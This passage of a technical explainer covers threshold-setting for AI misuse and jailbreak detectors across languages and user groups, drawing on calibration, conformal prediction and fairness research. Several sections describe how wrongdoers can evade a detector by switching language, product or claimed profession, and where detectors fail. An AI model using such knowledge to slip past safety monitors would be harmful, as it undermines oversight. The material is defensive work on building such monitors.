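Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or considered several answers. Grouping by topic alone may not be enough. For example, among computer security answers with a corrected score of 70–80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of answers were right, so the score looked well calibrated. But when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% for the rest. Adding the reasoning groups lowered the mean squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on the four sets of questions.

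On BeaverTails, correcting by topic lowered the mean squared error from 0.166 to 0.107, and adding reasoning groups lowered it to 0.102. However, the gap in the worst topic rose from 26 to 33 points, which could be due to chance. This directly tests a misuse detector as defined here, but Fedorova and colleagues report no false-positive rates for it, and the groups are topics, not languages or types of user. It is also unclear how much the topics contributed, because there is no comparison with a correction that ignores groups.

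#### Scores corrected on the wrong data

A correction fitted to one dataset can increase error on another. Fedorova and colleagues fitted topic corrections to PopQA, a set of trivia questions that Qwen usually got wrong. When they applied these corrections to MMLU, the mean squared error on MMLU rose from 0.233 to 0.432. Detommaso and colleagues also warn that their guarantees do not hold for adversarial prompts.

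### Why calibrated scores still give unequal false-positive rates

The homework app and the security tool had different false-positive rates even though their scores were perfectly calibrated. Multicalibration does not remove such gaps, because it fixes what a score means in each group but not how many people get a high one. If the score is calibrated in group $g$, a fraction $1-f$ of the inputs with score $f$ is benign. Averaging that fraction over the whole group, with unflagged inputs counting as zero, gives the share of inputs that are both benign and flagged. Dividing by the benign share, $1-\pi_g$, where $\pi_g$ is the group's misuse rate, gives

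$$\mathrm{FPR}_g=\frac{E[(1-f)\,\mathbf 1(f>t)\mid g]}{1-\pi_g}.$$

Suppose that every score is either 0 or 0.5 and is exactly calibrated. In one group 1% of prompts score 0.5, and in another 10% do. A threshold of 0.4 produces these results for 10,000 prompts in each group:

| | 1% of prompts score 0.5 | 10% of prompts score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flagged and misuse | 50 | 500 |
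| Flagged and benign | 50 | 500 |
| All benign prompts | 9,950 | 9,500 |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 100% |

A harmless user in the second group is ten times as likely to be flagged, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because all the flagged prompts have the same score. To bring the second group's false-positive rate down to 0.5%, the company would have to ignore about 90% of that group's flags at random and miss about 90% of the group's misuse.

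#### The impossibility results

Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that this conflict is unavoidable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates her result in terms of precision, the share of flags that are correct. With $r_g$ for the catch rate and $\mathrm{PPV}_g$ for the precision, the relation is

$$\mathrm{FPR}_g=\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}_g}{\mathrm{PPV}_g}\cdot r_g.$$

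If two groups have the same precision and catch rate, the group with the higher misuse rate must have a higher false-positive rate. This follows from counting flagged benign and flagged misuse inputs. In the example, both groups have 50% precision and a 100% catch rate, so their false-positive rates differ only because their misuse rates are 0.5% and 5%.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result without a threshold. They compared the average scores of negative cases (here, benign inputs) and positive cases (here, misuse) across groups. A calibrated score can't make both averages equal across groups unless the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) sums up this result and the one with a threshold as "you can't have it all". In the example, misuse averages 0.5 in both groups, but benign prompts average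 0.0025 in one and 0.026 in the other.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calibrated score can satisfy one equal-error constraint, such as equal miss rates. But any method that achieves this does no better than randomising some of an existing classifier's predictions.

#### Which property to choose

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with an example about weather. A forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are accurate, but the dry days in the first city had an 80% forecast of rain, compared with 20% for those in the second. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry, so the difference isn't a sign of discrimination. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) similarly argues against using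 equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness.

The better choice depends on what a flag does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends equal false-positive rates for decisions such as detention, where an error harms an innocent person, and suggests that equal miss rates may matter more for a screening test followed by a second look. Misuse detection is closer to detention when a flag blocks a user or counts towards a ban, and closer to screening when it sends the conversation to a stronger classifier. Calibrated scores are useful in either case because reviewers can compare a score of 0.3 in Swahili with a score of 0.3 in English. However, a company that has promised to flag at most 1% of harmless users in every group needs a different method.

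### Adding up a threshold from group terms

The scores can stay as they are if the threshold varies. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, set it with a sum:

$$T(x)=\lambda_0+\sum_{g:\,x\in g}\lambda_g.$$

Everyone's threshold starts at the base term $\lambda_0$, and each group they belong to adds or subtracts its own amount. Suppose the base is 2.33, Swahili adds 0.50, medicine adds 0.40 and the API subtracts 0.10. The nurse's threshold is then 3.13. If the scores of her harmless prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.8, the sum of the three group terms, this threshold flags 1% of them. The base threshold alone would flag 6.3%, and the highest-threshold rule, which gives her a threshold of 2.9, would flag 1.8%.

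To control false positives, the company fits the terms on benign inputs only. It chooses them to minimise the pinball loss, which penalises scores above the threshold much more than scores below it. For a target rate $\alpha$, a benign score $s$ and a threshold $T$, the loss is

$$L(T,s)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)(s-T) & \text{if } s>T,\\ \alpha\,(T-s) & \text{if } s\le T.\end{cases}$$

With a 1% target, each unit by which a score exceeds the threshold adds 0.99 to the loss, and each unit by which it falls below adds 0.01. Raising the Swahili term slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.99 times the increase for each flagged Swahili prompt and adds 0.01 times the increase for each unflagged one. If more than 1% of benign Swahili prompts are flagged, raising the term reduces the total loss, and if fewer than 1% are, lowering it does. At the minimum, the false-positive rate for Swahili prompts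 is therefore 1%. The same argument applies to medicine and the API because each has its own term, and to all users together because of the base term.

With fifty languages, five fields and four surfaces, this method needs 59 group terms, whereas separate cells need 1,000 thresholds. However, the 1% rate holds for Swahili prompts as a whole and for medical prompts as a whole, but not necessarily for medical prompts in Swahili. If the nurse's benign scores averaged 1.3 instead of 0.8, perhaps because the detector handles Swahili drug names badly, a threshold of 3.13 would flag 3.4% of her harmless prompts. Adding "medicine in Swahili" as another group would correct this if the company had enough examples.

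#### Tests of the additive threshold

Jung and colleagues compared methods on synthetic data with 20 overlapping groups, and on income predictions from US census data with groups defined by race and sex. They wanted the prediction ranges to contain the true value 90% of the time in every group. The additive method came close to 90% in all groups. A single threshold was too strict for some groups and too lenient for others. Using the most cautious threshold among a person's groups gave coverage well above 90% in several groups, but it made the prediction ranges wider. In a misuse detector, the equivalent drawback is that more misuse goes undetected.

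The additive method can still leave uneven rates within a group. For example, Swahili prompts with a threshold of 2.83 might have no false positives while those with a threshold of 3.13 have a rate of 3%. A second algorithm from Jung and colleagues checks each combination of group and threshold value and shifts the worst one, much as multicalibration does for scores. It took an average of 46 rounds on the synthetic data and 11 on census data from California. It sometimes missed the 90% target by a full percentage point, an error that would be as large as the target itself for a detector with a 1% target.

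### Extending the guarantee to new inputs

The fitted terms give a 1% false-positive rate on the calibration set, but the rate on new inputs will usually be somewhat higher because the terms were tuned to those particular prompts. Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès solved this problem in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (2023) by including the new input in the fit. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) presents Jung and colleagues' method in a similar form. For a misuse detector, the procedure is:

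1. Add the new input to the calibration set as if it were benign.
2. Refit all the terms.
3. Flag the input if its score is above its refitted threshold.

After the refit, at most 1% of the benign inputs in each group, counting the new one, score above their thresholds. So if the new benign input is exchangeable with the others, the same rank argument as for a single group limits its chance of being flagged to at most 1% for each group it belongs to.

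Each group still needs at least 99 benign examples for a 1% target, but one example can count towards several groups. With 99 prompts in each of 50 languages, 4,950 in total, a company could also cover its five fields and four surfaces if the prompts were spread across them. Treating every combination of language, field and surface as a separate group would require 20 times as many prompts.

#### Correcting the terms once

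Refitting for every prompt would take a lot of computation for a service with millions of users. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) describes an approach that takes less and also has an exact guarantee. To apply it to false positives, the company fits the additive terms on one part of the benign data and uses the rest to correct the fitted thresholds. For each group in the rest of the data, it subtracts the fitted thresholds from the scores and ranks the differences to find their cut-off, as in Mondrian conformal prediction. This cut-off is the group's correction. An input's final threshold is its fitted threshold plus the largest correction among its groups.

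If the corrections are 0.10 for Swahili, 0.04 for medicine and 0.02 for the API, the nurse's threshold rises by the largest of these, from 3.13 to 3.23. Each correction alone would keep its group within 1%, and using the largest can only reduce flags. The guarantee therefore holds even if the additive terms fit badly, although a bad fit would lower the catch rate.

Aldirawi and Guo compared a similar method with separate cells in a simulation with three overlapping groups. The system returned a set of possible answers, which could miss the right one at most 10% of the time. With 100 calibration examples, the error rate in a rare group was 12.1% with a single threshold, 6.2% with the overlapping method and 0.5% with separate cells. The rate for separate cells was so low because many cells had too few examples and had to allow every answer. Their sets contained an average of 6.3 of the eight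 possible answers, compared with 4.6 for the overlapping method.

Keeping the false-positive rate below a limit in each overlapping group doesn't guarantee that the overall rate stays below it. For example, half of the benign Swahili prompts might be medical, and half of the benign medical prompts might be in Swahili. If the detector flags none of the prompts that belong to both groups and 2% of the others, each group has a rate of 1%, but the rate across the two groups combined is 1.3%. To control the overall rate too, the company has to include "all users" as a group.

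#### Groups that depend on the label

Kandinsky conformal prediction, which Bairaktari and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows groups that overlap and depend on the label, such as "benign and Swahili" or "misuse and medical". Like the additive method, it fits all the groups together. A company concerned only with false positives doesn't need label-dependent groups, because it can leave misuse out of the calibration data.

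The fit also needs a finite-sample correction. Aldirawi and Guo simulated Kandinsky without one, using 6,400 examples and a target error rate of 10%. The actual error rate was 13.3% or 14.0%, depending on how the labels were related. Aldirawi and Guo's corrected methods stayed within the 10% limit but usually returned larger sets of answers.

### Losses of different severity, and proven limits

A false positive that triggers an extra check is less serious than one that leads to a ban. Aldirawi and Guo's methods can account for this by limiting an average loss instead of an error rate, as long as a more cautious setting never increases the loss. A company might count an extra check as 1 and a ban as 10. This takes more data, because a group needs at least $B/\alpha-1$ examples, where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ is the limit on the average. With a limit of 0.01, a group needs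 at least 99 examples when every false positive counts as 1, but 999 when the worst one counts as 10.

Aldirawi and Guo prove that this minimum applies beyond their own method. With fewer examples, any deterministic rule that uses only the group's own data and works for every possible distribution must choose the most cautious setting whenever the calibration data show no losses. For a misuse detector, that means flagging nothing in the group. The proof doesn't rule out methods that pool data across groups or use other information.

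Even for a group above the minimum size, the average false-positive rate may be below the target because the threshold has to be set at a whole-number rank. A group with 150 benign examples and a 1% target gets an average rate of 1/151, or 0.66%. With continuous scores, no deterministic rule that ignores the order of the calibration examples can guarantee a rate closer to 1% without sometimes exceeding it.

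With graded losses, calibrating each group separately and combining the results can also leave part of the allowed loss unused. In one of Aldirawi and Guo's examples, with three ordered answers and a loss limit of 0.10, this approach leaves one group with an average loss of only 0.04. Calibrating the combined system directly uses the full 0.10 in both groups and leaves fewer answers open. But it applies one correction to everyone, so its results depend on the group that needs the most caution.

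That dependence caused a problem in a test on 2,428 eye images graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic damage. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the calibration data for the correction, the group of severe cases had too few examples in 98% of runs. The direct method then left an average of 4.99 of the five grades open across all patients, compared with 3.77 when each group had its own correction. In the same way, too little data for one language could stop a misuse detector from flagging any user. For ordinary false positives, where every error counts equally, the direct method also has no advantage to offset this risk, because its thresholds are never lower than those from group-specific corrections with the same fitted terms.

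## What separate thresholds do to the overall catch rate

Giving each group its own threshold shifts false positives from some users to others and changes how much misuse the detector catches in total. Thresholds that give every group the same false-positive rate can catch slightly more misuse than one shared threshold if misuse is about equally common in every group. But they can miss a lot more if misuse is much more common in the group that the detector flags too often. If wrongdoers can choose their group, the thresholds that seemed to catch the most misuse may catch the least.

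### Spending a false-positive budget

Suppose a company can tolerate a fixed number of false positives a day and wants to catch as much misuse as possible. Group $g$ sends $M_g$ misuse attempts and $B_g$ benign inputs a day. At threshold $t_g$, the detector catches a share $r_g(t_g)$ of the misuse and flags a share $f_g(t_g)$ of the benign inputs. With a budget of $F$ false positives, the company has to choose the thresholds that

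$$\text{maximise } \sum_g M_g\, r_g(t_g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_g B_g\, f_g(t_g)\le F.$$

Lowering a group's threshold slightly catches some more misuse and adds some more false positives. Suppose that 10,000 extra false positives would buy 15 extra catches in one group and only 6 in another. The company should then lower the threshold in the first group and raise it in the second, which catches more misuse for the same number of false positives. It can keep doing this until the exchange rate is the same everywhere. If $m_g$ and $b_g$ are the densities of misuse and benign scores in group $g$, the condition is

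$$\frac{M_g\, m_g(t_g)}{B_g\, b_g(t_g)}=\lambda\quad\text{for every group } g.$$

The left-hand side is the odds of misuse among inputs that score exactly at the group's cut-off. So at the best thresholds, a borderline input is equally likely to be misuse whichever group it comes from. (This assumes that a higher score always means higher odds. A group can also get no budget at all, if its odds never reach $\lambda$.)

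If the score is a probability of misuse, calibrated within each group, then equal odds at the cut-off mean equal scores at the cut-off, so one threshold for everybody is optimal. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved the corresponding result for courts deciding which defendants to detain before trial. They fixed the number of people detained instead of the number detained wrongly, which leads to the same condition. They also proved that a court wanting equal false-positive rates does best by setting a risk threshold for each group, and noted that these thresholds are unlikely to be exactly equal in practice.

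Most misuse detectors produce raw scores that mean different things in different groups, so a single threshold on those scores is not necessarily optimal.

The calculation also treats all misuse as equally harmful. If a missed attempt in one field does ten times as much damage as elsewhere, the company should flag inputs in that field when the odds of misuse are a tenth of the threshold used elsewhere.

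### An example with equal misuse rates

Suppose group A sends 90% of the traffic and group B sends 10%, and both groups have one misuse attempt for every 10,000 benign inputs. In each group, benign and misuse scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In A, benign scores average 0 and misuse scores average 3. In B, the averages are 0.5 and 2, so benign inputs score higher than in A and the detector separates them from misuse less well. The company can flag at most 1% of all benign inputs.

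| | One threshold | Equal false-positive rates | Most misuse caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in A / B | 2.41 / 2.41 | 2.33 / 2.83 | 2.32 / 2.89 |
| False-positive rate in A / B | 0.8% / 2.8% | 1.0% / 1.0% | 1.02% / 0.84% |
| Catch rate in A / B | 72% / 34% | 75% / 20% | 75% / 19% |
| Overall catch rate | 68.4% | 69.5% | 69.5% |

With one threshold, the odds of misuse at the cut-off are about 15 in 10,000 in group A and 6 in 10,000 in group B, so the company devotes too much of its budget to B. At the best thresholds, the odds are about 12 in 10,000 in both groups. Thresholds that equalize false-positive rates come very close to this, and their overall catch rate is within about 0.01 percentage points of the best.

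The changes within each group are larger than the small overall gain. Out of every 1,000 misuse attempts, moving from one threshold to equal rates catches about 24 more in A and 14 fewer in B. Harmless users in B benefit most, because the detector flags them about a third as often as before, while it flags harmless users in A slightly more often. People who would be harmed by misuse in B, such as the targets of a scam written in B's language, lose some protection.

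### Different misuse rates

The next table keeps the same scores and the same budget but changes how common misuse is in B.

| Misuse rate in B, relative to A | Overall catch rate, one threshold | Overall catch rate, equal rates | Highest possible | B's false-positive rate at the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 71.8% | 74.4% | 75.4% | 0.006% |
| The same | 68.4% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.8% |
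| 2.7 times | 63.5% | 62.4% | 63.5% | 2.8% |
| 10 times | 52.2% | 46.3% | 56.0% | 6.4% |

When misuse is 2.7 times as common in B as in A, the shared threshold is the best possible. Above that ratio, even the shared threshold is too lenient towards B. When misuse is ten times as common in B, equalising the false-positive rates lowers the overall catch rate by almost 10 percentage points compared with the best thresholds and by 6 compared with the shared one. But the best thresholds then flag 6.4% of harmless inputs in B and 0.4% in A, so B's harmless users are flagged much more often because of other people's misuse.

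In the opposite case, where misuse in B is rare, the company catches the most misuse overall by setting B's threshold at 4.36, even though it then catches less than 1% of the misuse in B.

The best thresholds also depend on how well the detector separates misuse from legitimate use in B. If misuse scores in B averaged 3.5, B would be a shifted copy of A, and with equal misuse rates, equal false-positive rates would be exactly optimal. They would catch 75.0% of misuse overall, compared with 73.7% for one threshold. If misuse scores in B averaged only 1, the detector would work so poorly there that the best rule would flag almost nobody in B. That rule would catch only slightly more misuse overall than equal false-positive rates, 68.6% compared with 67.8%.

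To find the best thresholds, a company needs to know how common misuse is in each group, and it usually doesn't have that information. Suppose it believes misuse is ten times as common in B when the rates are the same. Its thresholds would catch 62.1% of misuse overall instead of 69.5%, and would flag 6.4% of harmless inputs in B. Thresholds that equalize false-positive rates can also be far from optimal, but a company can set them using harmless examples alone.

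### When wrongdoers choose their group

So far, the number of misuse attempts in each group has been fixed. But people can translate a prompt, claim a different profession or switch to another product. If enough of them move to the group with the lowest catch rate, the overall catch rate approaches that group's rate.

A company can prepare for this by making the lowest catch rate as high as its budget allows. In the example, thresholds of 2.89 in A and 1.89 in B do this. They catch 54% of misuse in both groups, so nobody gains by switching. The table assumes that some share of all wrongdoers picks the group with the lower catch rate, while the rest remain split 90 to 10.

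| Rule | False-positive rate in A / B | Overall catch rate, nobody switches | Half choose the weaker group | All choose the weaker group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.8% / 2.8% | 68% | 51% | 34% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 1.0% / 1.0% | 70% | 45% | 20% |
| Most misuse caught when nobody switches | 1.02% / 0.84% | 70% | 44% | 19% |
| Equal catch rates | 0.2% / 8.3% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

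Separate thresholds that equalize false-positive rates catch slightly more wrongdoers overall than a single threshold does, until about 7% of wrongdoers choose the weaker group. Thresholds that equalize catch rates do better than both only when that share exceeds about 41%.

Reacting after wrongdoers have moved has limited value. If all of them were in B, the company could use its whole budget there, flagging 10% of benign inputs in B and catching 59% of the misuse. But it would then catch nothing in A, so the wrongdoers could move back.

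The risk that attackers will switch to a group with a more lenient threshold depends on the group. A stated profession is easy to change, while verified status is harder to fake. An attacker who switches to a language that the model handles badly may get a less useful answer. Past records of misuse are a poor guide to how many people would switch, because the thresholds were different then. Attackers also keep designing new methods after a defence is in place, as Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*.

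Equalizing the catch rates means that the detector flags harmless users in B 43 times as often as those in A. If B is a language, its speakers suffer because the detector wasn't built well for them. A second classifier, like the one that Kramár and colleagues combined with their Gemini probe, could reduce the harm. If it cleared 88% of the harmless inputs that the first detector flagged in B, only 1% of B's harmless inputs would remain flagged. If it also wrongly cleared a tenth of the misuse that the first detector caught, the catch rate in B would be 49%, still far above the 20% that the first detector alone achieves at a 1% false-positive rate.

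Otherwise the detector itself has to improve. It would catch 54% of misuse in B at a 1% false-positive rate only if misuse scores there averaged 2.94 instead of 2.

### A comparison with watermark detectors

Few studies compare shared and separate thresholds at the same overall false-positive rate. The most detailed comparison concerns watermark detectors, not misuse detectors. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words, and the detector scores a text for that pattern. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarking schemes with three open models in eleven languages in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*. A false positive here is an unwatermarked text that the detector flags.

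They generated 500 texts with a watermark and 500 without for each combination of scheme, model and language. They did this once with base models, which continued the same sentences in every language, and once with chat-tuned models, which answered prompts written by native speakers. They then compared a shared threshold, set to flag 1% of the unwatermarked texts pooled across languages, with separate thresholds, each set to flag 1% of the unwatermarked texts in one language. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the eleven languages.

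| Scheme and model | Type of model | AUROC | Catch rate, shared threshold | Catch rate, separate thresholds | Worst language, shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram, Gemma | Base | 0.986 | 0.0% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| XSIR, Qwen | Base | 0.978 | 21.5% | 79.4% | 5.0% |
| Unigram, Mistral | Base | 0.996 | 86.8% | 97.1% | 63.8% |
| SynthID, Mistral | Chat-tuned | 0.991 | 90.5% | 90.3% | 78.2% |
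| KGW, Gemma | Chat-tuned | 0.900 | 38.9% | 41.1% | 22.2% |
| EXPEdit, Gemma | Chat-tuned | 0.621 | 22.5% | 23.7% | 8.4% |

Separate thresholds changed the average catch rate by less than 5 percentage points in 27 of the 36 combinations of scheme, model and type of model. The nine larger changes were all increases, and all involved the Unigram or XSIR scheme.

The largest gain from separate thresholds came where the calibration set was faulty. Gemma sometimes switched to a language other than the one requested, and those texts pushed the shared Unigram threshold up to 14.14, so high that the detector caught nothing. Separate thresholds raised the catch rate to more than 95% in nine languages but left it at zero in Hindi and Vietnamese, probably because wrong-language texts had distorted their thresholds too. Removing those texts worked better than setting separate thresholds: when Nemecek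 and colleagues did so, the shared threshold fell to 4.53 and the detector caught 98.7% on average.

For XSIR with Qwen, the difference between languages was real and remained after the same cleaning. Hindi texts scored high, and the shared threshold caught 82% of the watermarked ones, compared with 17% in English and 5% in Portuguese. With separate thresholds, the catch rate rose to 96% in Portuguese and fell to about 53% in Hindi. The threshold that gave Hindi a 1% false-positive rate was higher than the shared one, so the shared threshold must have flagged more than 1% of harmless Hindi texts. Separate thresholds therefore reduced false positives for Hindi writers, as they did for harmless users in group B.

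In 14 of the 18 chat-tuned combinations, separate thresholds changed the average catch rate by less than 5 points. This suggests that the low catch rates with chat-tuned models are not mostly a calibration problem, as Nemecek and colleagues concluded from AUROCs that were nearly always above 0.5. An AUROC of 0.90 is not very high for this purpose. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, it implies a catch rate of only about 30% at a 1% false-positive rate, so a catch rate of 41% does not indicate a misplaced threshold.

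The weakest language also changed from one combination to the next and wasn't always one with little training data. With Unigram and the chat-tuned Mistral, the shared threshold did worst in Spanish, catching 2% of watermarked texts. A company can't assume it knows which group wrongdoers would choose without measuring every group on its own system.

Small differences in these results mean little because each language's threshold depends on its five or so highest-scoring texts. The researchers also measured the false-positive rate on the same texts they used to set the threshold.

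### A jailbreak detector built from English examples

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that needs no training. It converts a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with the embeddings of 13,811 known unsafe prompts in English. The prompt's score is its similarity to the closest match.

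They tested it on four public datasets, in English and in Russian, Chinese and Arabic translation. The table shows results for one embedding model with Google's translations. Each language has its own threshold, set to flag about 1% of safe prompts.

| Dataset | Catch rate, English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic | Threshold, English / Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety | 25.6% | 22.2% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 0.79 / 0.74 |
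| Safe-guard | 91.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% | 82.3% | 0.68 / 0.66 |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Aegis | 3.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 6.4% | 0.81 / 0.73 |

English needs the highest threshold in every dataset, presumably because English prompts, safe or unsafe, look more like a list of English examples. With separate thresholds, the catch rates are fairly similar across languages, so most of the difference between languages was a shift in scores, which a threshold can fix. The differences between datasets are much larger, and no threshold makes the detector useful on Aegis, which contains more varied kinds of harm.

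In the safe-guard dataset, a badly placed threshold lowered the catch rate for Russian prompts. At a threshold of 0.70, the detector flagged 0.1% of safe prompts and caught 73.2% of unsafe ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.656 raised the false-positive rate to 1.0% and the catch rate to 85.3%.

Alanova and colleagues also proposed a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages, which they say keeps false positives strictly limited in most settings. None of their results tables is labelled as using 0.66, but their other figures contradict the claim for the prompt-injection-safety dataset. A stricter threshold of 0.725 flagged 28.4% of safe English prompts there, so 0.66 must flag at least as many. A separate experiment on the size of the list appears to use 0.66. With the full list, the false-positive rates were 80% in English and 29% in Arabic (translated with an open model), so the single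 threshold would wrongly flag English speakers much more often than Arabic speakers.

The shared threshold flags far more safe prompts than the separate thresholds do, so comparing their catch rates directly is unfair. All the translated prompts are machine translations. JailbreakBench has only 100 safe prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate there means one wrongly flagged prompt. For the translated safe-guard prompts, the paper gives an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.88 in one table and 0.98 to 0.99 in another. The higher figures fit the catch rates much better, since an AUROC of 0.855 would normally imply a catch rate near 20%.

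### What counts as equal treatment

A company may want its thresholds to be fair as well as to catch the most misuse. Fairness researchers have defended at least three standards it could apply, and each has a serious drawback.

#### Equal false-positive rates

The appeal of this standard is that harmless users have no control over how much misuse other members of their group commit.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a company that only maximises its own results has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group. The example where misuse in B was rare shows the same problem. Their rule of equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. A reliable borrower whom the lender turns down corresponds to a harmless user whom the detector flags, so in misuse detection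 the rule requires equal false-positive rates across groups. Under this rule, the lender loses profit when its predictions are poor, and can reduce the loss by collecting better data.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" estimated the lost profit using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the group. A lender that set the cut-off for each group at the same risk of default made the most profit. Cut-offs that met equal opportunity kept 92.8% of that profit, and a single cut-off on the raw score kept 99.3%. The incentive may be weaker in misuse detection, because much of the harm from missed misuse falls on victims rather than the company.

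The main objection to separate thresholds is that they treat equally risky people differently. In the earlier case, misuse is ten times as common in B as in A. With equal false-positive rates, the detector flags prompts in A that have a 0.12% chance of being misuse but lets through prompts in B that have a chance of almost 1%.

Separate thresholds can lower the overall catch rate substantially in practice. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to compare rules that each detained 30% of them. Equalising false-positive rates between black and white defendants raised estimated violent crime by those released by 7%, relative to the rule that prevented the most crime. But among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the crime-minimising rule would have detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

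#### Equal error rates in both directions

Hardt and colleagues also proposed a stricter standard called equalised odds, which requires the same false-positive rate and the same catch rate in every group. It rules out protecting a group's harmless users by leaving misuse in that group undetected. It also gives a company a strong reason to improve its detector for small groups, because the group with the worst predictions limits the results for every group.

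That limit is also the main objection to equalised odds. In the first example, the detector can catch only 20% of misuse in B at a 1% false-positive rate, so it must catch only 20% in A as well. No single threshold in A gives both rates, so the company would have to lower A's threshold to 1.70 and flag a random 23% of the inputs above it. The overall catch rate would fall from 70% to 20%, and nobody in B would be better off. In the credit data, equalised odds kept 80.2% of the maximum profit, giving up more than twice as much profit as equal opportunity did. Pleiss and colleagues showed that equalised odds also conflicts with calibration.

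A company could instead set a maximum false-positive rate and a minimum catch rate for all groups, and let the rates differ within those limits. If the maximum were 1% and the minimum 50%, no threshold would meet both limits in B, so the company would have to improve the detector there, but it wouldn't have to make detection in A worse on purpose.

#### A single standard of risk

Corbett-Davies and colleagues see a strong case for using one risk threshold, though they don't claim it is always right. A single threshold treats equally risky people alike and prevents the most harm for a given number of people detained. But two groups with the same average risk can still have different false-positive rates under it if one group has more high-risk people.

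This standard is only as fair as the risk estimates. In an example from the same paper, 20% of black and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. The algorithm gives black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40% and every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated for both groups, yet the court detains some black defendants and no white ones.

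In the example, someone withholds information deliberately, but a misuse detector can produce the same result because it lacks training data. If it can't tell harmful from harmless prompts in some language, a calibrated score gives every prompt in that language the language's average misuse rate. If that average is below the threshold, the detector misses all the misuse in the language. If it is above, as it might be in a small product that attracts many attackers, the detector flags every harmless user. Both outcomes satisfy a single standard of risk, so a company that adopts such a standard still has to check how well the score separates misuse from harmless use in each group.

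Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the harm while keeping a single threshold. A court can collect better data, raise the threshold for everyone, or replace detention with something milder, such as community supervision. A misuse detector can apply the third option by having a flag trigger an extra check before anyone is blocked. Harmless users in the worst-served group gain most from this because they are flagged most often.
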